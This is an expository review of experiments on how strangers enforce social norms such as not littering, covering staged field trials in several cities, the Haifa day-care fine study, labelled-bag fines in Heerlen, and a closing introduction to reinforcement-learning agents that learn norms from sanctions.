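In the spring of 2011, the Athens team staged 300 violations of two norms. In half of them, an actor walked a few metres ahead of a lone passenger and dropped a ball of coloured paper or an empty water bottle. In the other half, the actor stopped on the left side of an escalator, where people are expected to walk rather than stand, and blocked the person behind for about eight seconds.

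Passengers punished 6 of the 150 litterers, or 4 percent, and 29 of the 150 people blocking the escalator, or 19.3 percent. The true gap may be wider, because the actor on the escalator ignored the first request to move and the researchers counted punishment only if the passenger insisted. Another eight passengers asked once and gave up. Including them would raise the escalator rate to 24.7 percent.

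People's stated opinions would suggest the opposite. When the researchers surveyed 150 other passengers, 90.7 percent of those asked about littering said it would bother them "quite a lot" or "a lot", compared with 45.5 percent for blocking the escalator. Most respondents (89.3 percent) also thought that most or all passengers knew the norm against littering, while only a third thought so of the escalator rule.

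Some passengers may have punished violations on the escalator only because they were in a hurry. To limit this, the researchers chose short escalators next to stairs, avoided the morning rush and worked when trains ran every three minutes. They also asked the punishers afterwards for their reasons. Of the 23 who answered, 17 wanted to enforce the rule and five said only that they were in a hurry. If the same share of all 29 punishers wanted to enforce the rule, the rate of genuine enforcement was about 14.3 percent, still more than three times the rate for littering.

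Balafoutas and Nikiforakis think the difference lies in what a violation reveals about the violator. In Greece the escalator rule exists only in the subway, so someone standing on the left may not know it. A litterer almost certainly knows the rule, so breaking it suggests that they don't care what others think and may react badly to criticism. Among survey respondents who said they would stay silent, 71.9 percent feared retaliation from a litterer and 45 percent from someone blocking an escalator. Respondents who thought more passengers knew a norm were also less likely to say they would enforce it, although the correlation was weak (−0.18).

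Violators may also resent some requests more than others. A passenger who asks someone to move aside might only want to get past, but one who objects to litter is obviously teaching the litterer a lesson. The surveys can't separate this explanation from the previous one.

The researchers reject a third explanation, that a blocked passenger is a victim while someone who sees litter is closer to a third party. They reason that third parties should be less bothered than victims, yet passengers were more bothered by litter than by being blocked. But people who are bothered don't always speak up. In the diary study by Molho and colleagues, victims were far more likely than others to act on their urge to punish. The person blocking the escalator also stood right in front of the passenger, while the litterer was walking away, so the passenger would have had to call out or catch up.

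The 4 percent figure comes from only six people, and its 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 2 to 8 percent. Six cases are too few to show much about which litterers get punished. Across both norms, passengers punished actors who were 1.90 metres tall about as often as those who were 1.70 metres, and women about as often as men. Men did the punishing in 23 of the 35 cases, mostly on the escalators.

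Athenians are willing to punish in a laboratory. In the experiment by Herrmann and colleagues in 16 cities, 88.6 percent of the Athens students punished somebody at least once, compared with 82.6 percent in Zurich. Fear of retaliation probably explains part of the contrast with the subway, where an angry stranger can hurt someone. In Nikiforakis's laboratory game, 68.8 percent of players still punished when their targets could retaliate, but that retaliation could take away only money.

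Balafoutas and Nikiforakis suggest that even this low rate of punishment may be enough to maintain a well-established norm, since the station was free of litter. But the station also had cleaners, and some survey respondents said this was why they did not intervene. To test this, researchers would have to vary how often people punish littering and measure whether littering changes.

### Leaving a litterer to pick up the books

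The Athens passengers could either confront the litterer or do nothing. *Direct and indirect punishment among strangers in the field* (Balafoutas, Nikiforakis and Rockenbach, 2014) gave witnesses a safer option, which was to withhold help. At the two busiest stations in Cologne, drama students threw a paper cup onto a platform, and some of them dropped a pile of books soon afterwards, as if by accident. Witnesses who disapproved of the littering could refuse to help pick up the books. Other actors dropped books without littering first, to provide a baseline rate of helping.

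The University of Cologne published the main results in *How do we punish norm violators?* (2014):

| What the actor did | Witness helped with the books | Witness confronted the actor |
|---|---|---|
| Dropped books only | 39.7% | – |
| Littered only | – | 17.0% |
| Littered, then dropped books | 18.6% | 6.8% |

Littering lowered the chance of getting help by 21 percentage points, so about half of the people who would otherwise have helped did not. Another form of sanction was confronting the litterer, which 6.8 percent of witnesses did. Between 21 and 28 percent therefore imposed at least one of the two sanctions, depending on how many did both. When witnesses could only confront the litterer, 17 percent did. The option of withholding help, which was safer, seems to have led more people to respond, and most of them chose this milder response.

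Real litterers would probably not have realized they were being punished. Six in ten people who dropped books without littering also had to pick them up alone, so a litterer who got no help would have little reason to connect this with the cup. That ambiguity protects the witness from retaliation, but it also makes withholding help a poor way to teach a norm.

Women who littered were nearly five times as likely as men to be reprimanded, according to NYU Abu Dhabi's *The Unexpected Outcomes of Direct and Indirect Punishment*, while witnesses punished men mainly by withholding help. Balafoutas suggests that witnesses thought a woman was less likely to escalate the quarrel. This explanation fits the fear of retaliation in Athens, although the litterer's sex made no difference there.

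The researchers also tested whether punishers gain anything. In some trials, a second actor told the litterer off and then dropped a pile of books. Witnesses helped this person no more often than someone who dropped books without confronting anyone. That counts against the idea that people confront litterers to win onlookers' approval, although a later, larger study in German stations found otherwise.

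### A cup or a bag of rubbish

In 2015 the same team went back to the Cologne stations to find out whether people punish worse violations more. The actors, all women this time, threw either an empty coffee cup or a large paper bag containing the same cup and other rubbish. In half of the 404 trials they dropped books 10 to 15 seconds later. These are the results, from Balafoutas, Nikiforakis and Rockenbach (2016), in *Altruistic punishment does not increase with the severity of norm violations*:

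| | Cup | Bag of rubbish |
|---|---|---|
| Confronted, when no books fell | 18.63% | 21.00% |
| Confronted, when books fell | 11.00% | 7.84% |
| Confronted, all trials | 14.85% | 14.36% |
| Helped with the books | 13.00% | 11.76% |

The bag made no significant difference to any of these rates. In the earlier experiment, 42.9 percent of witnesses had helped an actor who dropped books without littering, which is higher than the 39.7 percent above, probably because it covers only the women. So people did withhold help from litterers, but about as often for a cup as for a bag. Two assistants also rated the 59 reprimands as mild, medium or severe, and found no significant difference in severity between the cup and the bag.

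As in 2014, fewer people confronted the litterer when books fell (9.4 percent) than when they didn't (19.8 percent). Balafoutas and colleagues infer that people prefer withholding help to confronting the litterer. But witnesses couldn't know that the books were about to fall, so the accident can only have influenced people who had not yet spoken after 10 to 15 seconds. Some of them may have been satisfied with not helping, and others may have been distracted.

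The main finding contradicts the laboratory results. In Fehr and Gächter's experiments, players spent at least 2.25 times as much on punishing large violations as on small ones. With about 100 trials in each condition, the Cologne experiment would almost certainly have detected a difference of that size, but it could easily have missed a smaller one. A rough confidence interval for all the trials is consistent with the bag having raised the rate of confrontation by about six percentage points.

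The bag may also have been only a little worse than the cup. In a survey at the stations, people rated how much the littering would bother them from 0 to 3, and the average was 1.96 for the cup and 2.19 for the bag. Balafoutas and colleagues note that this 11.7 percent increase is close to the 15 percent increase in anger in Fehr and Gächter's questionnaire, where the larger violation led to three times as much punishment. Comparing these percentages is misleading because the survey scale starts at 0 and the questionnaire scale at 1. Measured against the length of each scale, annoyance rose by 8 percent in Cologne and anger by 12 percent in the laboratory. People considered the bag worse than the cup, but the difference was probably smaller than the one between the two violations in the laboratory.

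### Why worse littering didn't bring more punishment

Fear of retaliation could explain why people didn't confront the woman with the bag more often. Among survey respondents who disliked the littering but would stay silent, 53.7 percent cited this fear for the cup and 67 percent for the bag. The difference is barely significant (P = 0.049), but it fits the explanation for the Athens escalator results, that a more flagrant violation suggests a more dangerous violator. Similarly, in a laboratory experiment by Nikiforakis and Engelmann, players punished extreme free riders less often than moderate ones when punishment could start a long feud, and the extreme free riders were more likely to retaliate.

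So a worse violation makes people both angrier and more afraid of retaliation. In most laboratory experiments only the anger increases, because punishing a large violation is no riskier than punishing a small one. Molho and colleagues likewise suggest that the risk of retaliation could help explain why bystanders rarely intervene in severe offences.

Nobody in the survey said they would help a litterer to avoid retaliation, so fear doesn't explain why the bag had no effect on helping. Most respondents said they would either withhold help from anyone who littered or help anyone because it is the right thing to do. Of the people who would withhold help from at least one of the two litterers, 90.3 percent would withhold it from both. The cup had already reduced helping to 13 percent, which also left little room for a further drop.

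If punishment doesn't increase with the offence, it may deter only minor violations. Suppose, with invented numbers, that dropping a cup saves a person 1 unit of effort and leaving a whole bag saves 3. If 15 percent of witnesses speak up, and a reprimand is as unpleasant as losing 8 units, the expected loss is 1.2 units in both cases, which is enough to deter someone from dropping the cup but not from leaving the bag.

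Balafoutas and colleagues argue that their result violates a key condition of "all models" in which altruistic punishment explains cooperation. That claim seems too strong, because in Henrich and Boyd's model and in Axelrod's, people either follow the rule or break it, so no violation is large enough to require more punishment than another. The result is a problem for theories in which people choose how much to contribute and punishment has to increase with the shortfall. It also supports the researchers' proposal that a society of strangers should leave serious offences to institutions whose officers have less to fear.

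### Crowds in Bern, Zurich and New York

Berger and Hevenstone (2016), in *Norm enforcement in the city revisited*, repeated the Athens littering trials in three other cities but staged them in front of crowds. They waited for a tram or subway train to let its passengers off, and then one of them tossed an empty bottle near a bin without hitting it. Fradera (2016), in *Researchers chucked litter on the streets of New York and Bern*, gives the results:

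| Reaction | Bern | Zurich | New York |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confronted the litterer | 10% | About the same as Bern | 4% |
| Picked up the bottle | 13% | 26% | Less than in Bern |
| Shook their head or muttered | About 25% | Not measured | Less than in Bern |
| Any of these | Nearly half | Not measured | About a third |

Counting only confrontations misses most of the disapproval. In Bern, people muttered or shook their heads more than twice as often as they confronted the litterer. Such reactions are safer than confrontation, and a litterer can notice them, whereas a refusal to help is harder to recognize as disapproval because it could have many causes. Picking up the bottle repaired the damage and may also have embarrassed the litterer, intentionally or not. People did this more often when the bottle lay closer to the bin.

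These percentages measure how often anyone in the crowd reacted, so each person's chance of reacting was lower. If ten people see someone litter and each has a 4 percent chance of speaking up, as in Athens, the chance that at least one will is 1 − 0.96¹⁰, or about 34 percent. In New York, the chance that anyone in the crowd reacted was 4 percent. Either New Yorkers are much less willing to intervene than Athenians, or people in a crowd leave it to one another. The second-order free-rider problem would predict the second explanation, but a proper test would have to compare lone witnesses with crowds in the same place.

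The Zurich trials were meant to test whether the Swiss result was due to Bern's small size. People in Zurich confronted litterers about as often as people in Bern and picked up the bottle more often, so Fradera concludes that the difference between the countries is cultural. But Zurich is also far smaller than New York, and the New York trials took place in the subway, so city size or setting could still explain the difference.

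Berger and Hevenstone also varied the surroundings, placing bags of rubbish around the bin in some trials and making the area as clean as they could in others. Passers-by confronted the litterer in nearly 8 percent of cases when the area was clean and in less than 3 percent when it was dirty. They picked up the bottle in 16 percent of cases in clean surroundings and in little more than 1 percent in dirty ones. In Bern, passers-by twice tried to remove the researchers' rubbish bags.

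Litter therefore seems to weaken the norm in two ways. The early studies found that people litter more where there is already litter, and in this experiment they also objected less when someone else littered there. Each effect would make the other worse. People may have objected less because they thought nobody cares about a dirty place, or just because they thought one more bottle there does little harm, but the experiment doesn't show which.

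In *Social capital is associated with cooperation and indirect norm enforcement*, Berger (2023) later compared two neighbourhoods of Bern, one where residents had strong networks and trusted one another and one where they did not. In 123 staged trials, direct confrontation was rare in both, but indirect enforcement was more common in the neighbourhood with more trust. Residents there also expected others to follow norms, which might make them more willing to show disapproval. Because the study compared only two neighbourhoods, another difference between them could explain the result.

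### What people say and what they do

Winter and Zhang (2018) ran the largest of these experiments in 2017, near metro entrances in ethnically mixed parts of Bonn and Cologne, and reported it in *Social norm enforcement in ethnically diverse communities*. In 3,249 trials, an actor carelessly threw a coffee cup towards a bin as a lone pedestrian approached. Beforehand, the researchers had shown 227 people in the same areas a picture of someone littering; 84.6 percent said it would bother them very much, and 55.5 percent said they would speak up. In the experiment, 10.2 percent of pedestrians spoke up.

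Respondents in Athens had overstated their willingness to act by a similar factor, with 18.7 percent saying they would confront a litterer, compared with the 4 percent who did. This limits the evidence on fear of retaliation, because the surveys collected reasons only from people who said they would stay silent. They did not cover the many others who evidently expect to speak up and then don't.

The rates of confrontation also varied a good deal between experiments:

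| Experiment | Who saw the littering | Confronted the litterer |
|---|---|---|
| Athens, 2011 | One passenger walking behind | 4% |
| Cologne, published 2014 | A passenger on a platform | 17% |
| Cologne, 2015 | One passenger standing on a platform | 20% |
| Bern, published 2016 | A crowd leaving a tram | 10% |
| New York, published 2016 | A crowd leaving a subway train | 4% |
| Bonn and Cologne, 2017 | One pedestrian walking past | 10% |

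(The two earlier Cologne figures are for trials in which no books fell.)

The staging may affect the rates in this table as much as the city does, so the table is not a reliable ranking of cities. The rate in Cologne's stations was almost twice the rate at the metro entrances of Bonn and Cologne. Someone waiting for a train has time to decide what to say and can't easily walk on, while a pedestrian can pass the litterer in a few seconds without deciding anything.

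The studies found no consistent difference between men and women in who punished litterers. In Athens men punished more than women, but in Bonn and Cologne women reprimanded the litterer in 12.3 percent of trials and men in 8.1 percent. Older pedestrians also spoke up more often than younger ones.

### Who reprimands whom

Winter and Zhang studied how ethnicity affects enforcement. They employed four actors who looked like native Germans and three who looked like members of an ethnic minority. An assistant judged whether each pedestrian had a migration background. The table gives the share of trials in which the pedestrian reprimanded the litterer, with the number of trials in brackets.

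| | Native litterer | Minority litterer |
|---|---|---|
| Native observer | 8.7% (1,348) | 19.1% (810) |
| Minority observer | 3.9% (676) | 7.7% (415) |

Both groups of observers reprimanded minority litterers about twice as often as native ones. Native observers also spoke up more than twice as often as minority observers, regardless of who had littered. Different attitudes to litter can't easily explain this gap between observers, because in the survey the two groups disapproved of littering equally and were equally likely to say they would object.

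Earlier research had suggested that people mostly enforce norms within their own ethnic group, where they know one another and gossip spreads. Strangers outside a metro station have no such ties. Winter and Zhang explain the pattern by social status. People with higher status tend to be more assertive, and people with lower status receive more sanctions. If immigrants and their descendants have lower status in Germany, natives should reprimand minorities most and minorities should reprimand natives least. Rates between people of equal status should be similar, and the two observed rates, 8.7 and 7.7 percent, did not differ significantly.

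Fear of retaliation could also explain the pattern, if minority observers expect a worse reaction from a native German or less support from onlookers. Some natives may have assumed that a minority litterer didn't know the rule, as passengers in Athens may have assumed about people blocking the escalator. The experiment didn't measure fear or beliefs about what the litterer knew.

With only seven actors, differences between individuals could also have affected the results. Two of the three minority actors were women, compared with two of the four native actors, and people in the Cologne stations had reprimanded women far more than men. But if every actor had littered equally often, the minority rate would be only about 1.2 times the native rate even if people reprimanded women five times as often as men, and the observed ratio was about 2. Winter and Zhang's results also held in statistical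 models that allowed for differences between actors.

They then calculated how often an average litterer would face a reprimand in neighbourhoods with different populations:

P = Σ p_ij · e_ij

Here p_ij is the probability that the observer belongs to group *i* and the litterer to group *j*, and e_ij is the rate at which observers from group *i* reprimand litterers from group *j*. The formula adds up the reprimand rates for the four kinds of encounter, weighting each by how common that encounter is. Winter and Zhang assume that both groups litter equally often and that people meet at random.

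In a neighbourhood where 30 percent of people belong to a minority, both observer and litterer are native in 0.7 × 0.7 = 49 percent of encounters. A native sees a minority litterer in 0.7 × 0.3 = 21 percent, a minority observer sees a native litterer in another 21 percent, and both belong to a minority in 9 percent. So

P = 0.49 × 8.7 + 0.21 × 19.1 + 0.21 × 3.9 + 0.09 × 7.7 = 9.8 percent

If 70 percent of people belong to a minority, the weights for native–native and minority–minority encounters change places:

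P = 0.09 × 8.7 + 0.21 × 19.1 + 0.21 × 3.9 + 0.49 × 7.7 = 9.4 percent

For the areas they studied, where 33.6 percent of the pedestrians had a migration background, Winter and Zhang calculate a rate of 9.76 percent. An entirely native neighbourhood would have a rate of 8.7 percent. They conclude that social control tends to increase with diversity, at least up to a point. With these rates, it peaks at about 9.9 percent when a little over 40 percent of residents belong to a minority. An increase of 1.2 percentage points is small, and the average hides who bears it:

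| Minority share of residents | Risk for a native litterer | Risk for a minority litterer | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 8.7% | – | 8.7% |
| 30% | 7.3% | 15.7% | 9.8% |
| 70% | 5.3% | 11.1% | 9.4% |

A native litterer is less likely to be reprimanded in a mixed neighbourhood than in an entirely native one, because minority observers rarely speak up. The average reprimand rate rises in mixed neighbourhoods only because more of the litterers belong to the group that people reprimand most. Winter and Zhang point out that this unequal enforcement may not make anyone litter less. People who notice that others are stricter with them may see a reprimand as hostility rather than as a message about litter.

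### When an immigrant does the reprimanding

*Parochialism, social norms, and discrimination against immigrants* (Choi, Poertner and Sambanis, 2019) reports a 2018 experiment on how people treat an immigrant who enforces the norm against littering. The researchers staged 1,614 scenes in 29 German railway stations, before a total of 7,142 bystanders. A German man dropped a coffee cup, a woman asked him to pick it up, and he grudgingly obeyed. A woman then took a phone call and dropped a bag of oranges, which rolled across the platform. In some scenes she had reprimanded the man herself, and in others she had only stood by while someone else did.

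The woman with the oranges was either a native German or an immigrant who wore a hijab, a Christian cross or neither. At least one bystander helped in 78.3 percent of scenes with a German woman and in 76.4 percent with an immigrant who wore a cross or no religious symbol. When the same immigrant wore a hijab, the figure fell to 66.3 percent. The gap between the German women and the immigrant in a hijab was 12 percentage points overall and almost 22 in Saxony.

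Reprimanding the litterer brought a woman more help, whoever she was:

| | Someone else reprimanded the litterer | She reprimanded the litterer |
|---|---|---|
| German woman | 73.3% | 83.9% |
| Immigrant woman in a hijab | 60.4% | 72.9% |

Choi and colleagues emphasise that a hijab wearer who enforced the norm got as much help as a German woman who did not, and they see this as evidence that shared norms can reduce discrimination. But the German woman also got more help when she enforced the norm, so the gap between the two narrowed only from 12.9 percentage points when neither enforced it to 11.0 when both did.

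These results disagree with the 2014 experiment in Cologne, where people who reprimanded a litterer got no extra help. The dataset for *Direct and indirect punishment among strangers in the field* apparently has 447 cases across four conditions, so the Cologne experiment could easily have missed a benefit of 10 or 12 percentage points. The two studies also made different comparisons. In Cologne, the punisher was compared with someone who had dropped books when nobody had littered. In the later study, the other woman had watched a man litter and left it to someone else to object. Bystanders may have admired the woman who spoke up, or thought slightly less of the one who didn't.

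The observers who recorded the bystanders' behaviour knew what the women had done and what they were wearing. This could have influenced borderline judgements, although two observers usually recorded each scene independently. The reprimand was also as safe as possible for the woman, since the litterer always complied. Choi, Poertner and Sambanis explain in *Supplementary Information for Parochialism, Social Norms, and Discrimination Against Immigrants* that they cast only women as enforcers to reduce the risk of a physical conflict with bystanders. It is still unknown whether a man would win the same goodwill by telling a stranger to pick up a cup.

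## How penalties and messages change what people expect of each other

Reprimands as rare as those in the staged trials could still help to create a norm if they change what onlookers believe. The process might go roughly like this:

1. Someone drops a cup, and a bystander objects where other people can see or hear it.
2. The onlookers conclude that people here disapprove of littering and sometimes say so.
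3. More of them carry their cups to the bin, some to avoid a reprimand and some because they prefer to do what others approve of.
4. Bystanders have fewer cups to object to, so reprimands become rare, although people would still object if they had to.

Leibo and colleagues describe a similar process. They conjecture that a population with a norm will tend to keep it, because people who see a sanction become more likely both to comply and to sanction others, and that newcomers will adopt the norm for the same reasons. Newcomers also have to recognise sanctions. For example, an anthropologist living with Inuit people in northern Canada missed repeated warnings against showing her emotions in public, so her hosts had to use stronger and stronger sanctions.

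The evidence for this sequence is uneven. Staged littering experiments show that some bystanders object. In public goods games, contributions rise when players can punish, and in long games punishment then declines. There is much less evidence that seeing a sanction changes onlookers' beliefs about what others disapprove of. Abbink and colleagues found a link between punishment and harsher judgements, but it is only suggestive.

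### A threshold for littering

A calculation with invented numbers shows why onlookers' beliefs could matter so much. As before, a person litters if the convenience of littering, c, exceeds the chance of a reprimand times its sting.

If one bystander speaks up 10 percent of the time, the sting must exceed 10c to deter the person. If ten bystanders each speak up that often, independently, the chance that at least one will is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or 65 percent. The sting then only has to exceed about 1.5c, so a mild remark could be enough.

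But bystanders probably don't act independently. If each of the ten leaves it to the others, and each one's chance of speaking up drops to 1 percent, the chance of a reprimand is again only about 10 percent. Bystanders also react to the same things, so a litterer who looks dangerous may silence all of them.

Berger and Hevenstone found that passers-by confronted a litterer more often in clean surroundings than in dirty ones. Suppose each of ten passers-by speaks up 10 percent of the time when the floor is clean but only 2 percent of the time when it is littered, and that they otherwise act independently. The chance of at least one reprimand is then 65 percent on a clean floor and 18 percent on a littered one. If the convenience of dropping a cup is worth c and a reprimand is as unpleasant as losing 3c, the expected loss from littering is 1.95c on the clean floor and 0.55c on the littered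 one. Littering is therefore worthwhile only where the floor is already littered, so the floor tends to stay as it is.

Both states are stable, and one tidy passenger can't move the platform from one to the other. A thorough cleaning could, and so could a campaign that persuaded each bystander to object at least 4 percent of the time even when the floor was dirty, since that would raise the chance of a reprimand to a third. But the campaign would work only if people noticed the change, because they decide whether to litter based on how likely they think a reprimand is.

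### When a fine becomes a price

An official penalty also changes what people believe, sometimes in unintended ways. *A Fine is a Price* (Gneezy and Rustichini, 2000) studied ten private day-care centres in Haifa, Israel, that closed at 4 p.m. When parents came late, a teacher had to stay with the children. The researchers counted late arrivals for four weeks, and then six randomly chosen centres announced a fine of 10 shekels, about $2.70, for each child collected more than ten minutes late. After 12 weeks, these centres dropped the fine without explanation. The table, calculated from the paper's data, shows the average number of late arrivals per centre each week.

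| | Weeks 1–4, no fine | Weeks 5–8, fine | Weeks 9–16, fine | Weeks 17–20, fine removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six centres that introduced a fine | 8.0 | 12.3 | 18.5 | 18.7 |
| Four centres that did not | 10.0 | 9.1 | 9.3 | 8.3 |

Lateness more than doubled in the centres with the fine and stayed at the higher level after the fine ended. Between the first four weeks and the last four, it rose in all six of these centres and in none of the others. If the fine had no effect, the six largest increases would all occur in those six centres by chance only once in 210 times. Parents still collected their children on time about nine times out of ten.

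Gneezy and Rustichini suggest several explanations. The contract didn't mention lateness, so parents may have feared a drastic response, such as their child's exclusion, if they were late too often. The fine may then have convinced them that the worst penalty was 10 shekels. Alternatively, parents may have seen the teacher's extra time as a favour they shouldn't abuse, until the fine made it a service they could buy for less than the 15 to 20 shekels an hour that a babysitter earned. Or the centres may have had two stable states, like the platform. Once several parents are late, one more adds almost nothing to the teacher's burden, so nobody has much reason to hurry.

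If the fine had become a price, lateness should have fallen in the last four weeks, when the fine was gone and the teacher was doing parents a favour again, but it didn't. To explain this, Gneezy and Rustichini propose a further norm, "once a commodity, always a commodity", though they admit that using three norms to explain three facts isn't ideal. The first explanation needs no extra norm, because parents who have learned that the owner is lenient don't forget it. But nobody asked the parents what they believed, and the researchers conclude that they can't settle the question with their data.

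Metcalf, Satterthwaite and colleagues (2020), in *Is a Fine Still a Price?*, described the same situation to people recruited online and asked how they would behave. Respondents expected to be late less often when there was a fine, and returned to their original answers when it was removed. The researchers also found no sign of the shift in social and moral concerns that Gneezy and Rustichini had proposed. This is weak evidence against the original result, because people are poor at predicting their own behaviour in such surveys, as the littering studies showed. But the original result is also weak support for a general rule, because it comes from only ten centres in one city.

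Fines can deter. *The Response to Fines and Probability of Detection* (Bar-Ilan and Sacerdote, 2001) found that drivers ran far fewer red lights when the fine or the risk of being caught went up. In Israel, the fine for running a red light was already 1,000 shekels when parents in Haifa were paying 10. Raising a fine like that doesn't turn a favour into a service. A fine probably risks being treated as a price mainly when it is small and replaces an unwritten obligation.

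### Adding a message to a weak penalty

Telling people about the norm might keep them from mistaking a small penalty for a price. Bicchieri, Dimant and Xiao (2021), in *Deviant or Wrong?*, tested this with 418 people at the University of Pennsylvania, who played a trust game in pairs. An investor and a trustee each started with 8 units. The investor could send the trustee 0, 4 or 8 units, which the experimenter tripled. The trustee then decided how much to return. Investors could ask for half of the tripled amount, and nearly always did.

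In some versions, a trustee who returned less than the investor had asked for lost 5 units. This penalty was too small to make a selfish trustee comply. By ignoring the request, the trustee could keep 6 units if the investor had sent 4, or 12 if the investor had sent 8, and would lose only 5 in either case.

Some players also read that most people in an earlier survey thought trustees should return at least half (an injunctive norm). Others read that most trustees in an earlier experiment had returned at least half (a descriptive norm). The table shows the average share of the tripled amount that trustees returned when investors had made the request.

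| | Investor sent 4 | Investor sent 8 |
|---|---|---|
| No penalty, no message | 28.7% | 36.5% |
| Penalty only | 34.4% | 36.8% |
| Message about what people should do | 23.7% | 30.5% |
| Message about what people did | 23.3% | 30.9% |
| Penalty and message about what people should do | 42.7% | 31.6% |
| Penalty and message about what people did | 32.1% | 22.2% |

Neither the penalty nor either message significantly changed average returns by itself. Combining the penalty with a message about what people should do raised the rate at which trustees returned at least half from 40 to 77 percent, but only when complying was cheap. When complying was expensive, adding a message about what people did doubled the rate at which trustees returned nothing, from 26 to 52 percent.

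In 2020, Bicchieri and colleagues asked other people about the game to find out why. Of 178 students, 35 percent thought a trustee should return at least half after receiving the smaller transfer, compared with 53 percent after the larger one. Players therefore had more to learn from the message about what people should do when the transfer was small. In a separate survey, people doubted that the message about what most trustees did applied to large transfers. The researchers suggest that some trustees saw a penalty backed by such a message as unjustified and felt free to keep the money.

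The finding that the combination does harm needs another test. Bicchieri and colleagues hadn't predicted it, and they recruited extra players for the versions with the message about what people did because those results had surprised them. When they accounted for each player's repeated decisions, they found a drop of 10 to 12 percentage points, which was significant at the 5 percent level in only one of two analyses.

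The experiment also doesn't show what onlookers learn from a sanction. Trustees learned about the norm from a written message, not by watching someone else be penalised, and the researchers measured beliefs in different people four years later. Still, it suggests that a penalty works better when people know that others think the punished behaviour is wrong. Bicchieri and colleagues also cite earlier experiments in which weak penalties increased contributions to a public good when group members had chosen the penalties themselves. They think the choice signalled that the others were willing to contribute.

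### Learning to punish together

People may also have to learn from one another that punishing is worthwhile. In *Cultural evolution in the laboratory*, groups of ten students played a public goods game in which punishment worked only if several of them took part. A student gained 40 cents by giving nothing instead of the maximum of 50 cents. Each punisher fined everyone who had given too little 10 cents, so it took four punishers to cancel the gain.

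The students wrote anonymous messages before or after each round, depending on the experiment, and the experimenter read them aloud. In one experiment, each group also left written advice for the next group. In another, some members came back to play with newcomers, and the experimenter announced which messages came from returning players.

When punishing cost 1 cent, it declined over several generations in all four series of groups, sometimes to zero, and then recovered. In the three series that ran long enough to level off, between four and five of the ten students usually punished, which is about the number needed to make free riding pointless. The fourth series had also reached four punishers when it ended. When punishing cost 2 or 5 cents, it showed no clear lasting increase.

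Advice mattered, but it wasn't enough to keep people punishing. One of the 1-cent series began with advice from a group where nine of ten members had recommended punishing, and punishing still fell to zero before it recovered. A single experienced player who urged punishment made no difference to newcomers, but when two did so, the rate at which newcomers punished rose from 14 to 38 percent. Perhaps hearing it from two players made it believable that enough others would join in, as the signals do in the model by Boyd, Gintis and Bowles.

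The sequence of steps for littering predicts that punishment eventually becomes rare. It didn't in this game, probably because of the rules. Players decided whether to punish before they saw what others had contributed, and they paid their cent even if nobody had fallen short. A passenger on a platform, by contrast, has to speak up only when someone litters.

We can't tell from the experiment how much the messages contributed, because every group had them. Punishment also had little room to improve cooperation, since even groups of complete newcomers in the second experiment gave about 45 of their 50 cents. When punishment was free, about eight of the ten students punished, and the heavy fines sometimes left groups poorer than those that had to pay a cent to punish.

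### Official fines and campaigns

A fine for littering is usually much more painful than a stranger's remark, but few people see anyone receive one. In *Salience of Law Enforcement*, Dur and Vollaard (2018) tested the effect of making enforcement visible. Residents of the Dutch city of Heerlen paid €1 each time they put a rubbish bag in a shared container, and some dumped their bags beside it. Every working day, two officers searched for names and addresses in bags dumped at 56 of the messiest places. About 5 percent of dumped bags led to a fine of €90.

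Dumping a bag thus saved €1 and a little effort but brought an expected loss of €4.50. Residents disposed of roughly 95 percent of their bags properly, but the dumping continued. Someone who cared only about the money would dump a bag only if they thought the chance of a fine was below about 1 percent. Residents could easily have underestimated that chance, because the officers came when most people were at work and the fines arrived by post.

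At 28 of the 56 places, chosen at random, the officers began sticking bright orange labels on the bags they had searched. Each label stated that law enforcement had found the bag and that the fine was at least €90. The fine and the officers' routine stayed the same. Over five weeks, the amount of dumped rubbish fell by about 30 percent compared with the other places, but the result was only marginally significant.

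The weekly pattern makes the effect more believable. In weeks when the officers did their rounds in the morning, before the cleaners had finished, they labelled about 40 percent of dumped bags, and dumping fell by 55 percent. In weeks with afternoon rounds they labelled only about 10 percent, and dumping didn't fall.

A visible sanction seems to have influenced people who had not received it. But Dur and Vollaard can't tell whether the labels raised residents' estimate of the risk of being fined or just reminded them of it. The labels may also have reminded people of a norm. Some of the dumping apparently moved to places without labels, though, which looks more like avoiding a fine than adopting a norm.

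Most litter fines are far less visible. Fung and Wodak's *Are fines for littering effective in reducing and preventing littering behaviour* found no relationship between the number of fines and the amount of litter in New South Wales, Australia. That doesn't prove fines are useless, because the litter counts were erratic and many other things affect them. But one person who had been fined said it had taught them "to litter more carefully". People who had been fined also kept it private, so their friends and neighbours could learn nothing from it.

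A handful of offenders in England gave similar answers when interviewed for Keep Britain Tidy's *The Effectiveness of Enforcement on Behaviour Change* (2011), and one of them now checks that nobody is looking. Leibo and colleagues suggest that people may at first obey a new law only when an enforcer is present and later follow it when they are alone. These offenders had only got as far as looking out for the enforcer. English authorities still fine people for littering, and when they do, they must now consider the government's *Litter enforcement powers*, updated in March 2026.

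Messages without penalties have also worked poorly, in Vienna and elsewhere. In Indianapolis, the Behavioral Insights Team chose half of 206 bus stops and put up signs there encouraging riders to use the bins. According to GCN (2022), a news site for state and local government, stops with signs had about 14 pieces of litter and the others about 15, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The signs gave riders no reason to expect that anyone would object if they littered.

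Enforcement is still difficult when officials do it, as Balafoutas and colleagues propose for serious violations. Officers in New South Wales told Fung and Wodak that litterers can be confrontational and often refuse to identify themselves, and many officers would rather take a softer approach than issue a fine. About 65 percent of litter fines there come through a scheme called Report to EPA, which lets the public report litterers to the state's environment agency. This avoids confrontation, but the fine arrives by post, so witnesses to the littering don't see the penalty.

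A reprimand is milder than a fine, but it is immediate and other people can hear it. None of these studies compared the two in the same place, so it isn't clear which does more to keep a street clean. Keep Britain Tidy reports a 2011 survey in which 74 percent of Londoners thought an official was unlikely to catch and fine someone who dropped litter in a town centre, and 76 percent thought another member of the public was unlikely to challenge the litterer.

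## Reinforcement-learning agents that acquire norms from sanctions, from 2020

Researchers can't easily observe what a bystander learns from someone else's reprimand, but in a simulation they can record every sanction and test an artificial agent at any point in its training. The players in Axelrod's simulation learned nothing during their lives, and they could punish by making a single choice. Since 2020, researchers have studied norms with agents that start out knowing nothing and have to learn even how to catch an offender.

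A reinforcement-learning agent is a program that learns by trial and error. It observes its surroundings, chooses an action and receives a number called a reward, and it gradually changes its behaviour to collect more reward. If several agents share a world and each learns only from its own reward, they tend to free ride for the same reason that selfish people do. On the invented platform, an agent that tries both actions learns that dropping a cup earns 0.95 more reward than carrying it. Its reward doesn't include the other passengers' losses, so nothing in its training discourages littering.

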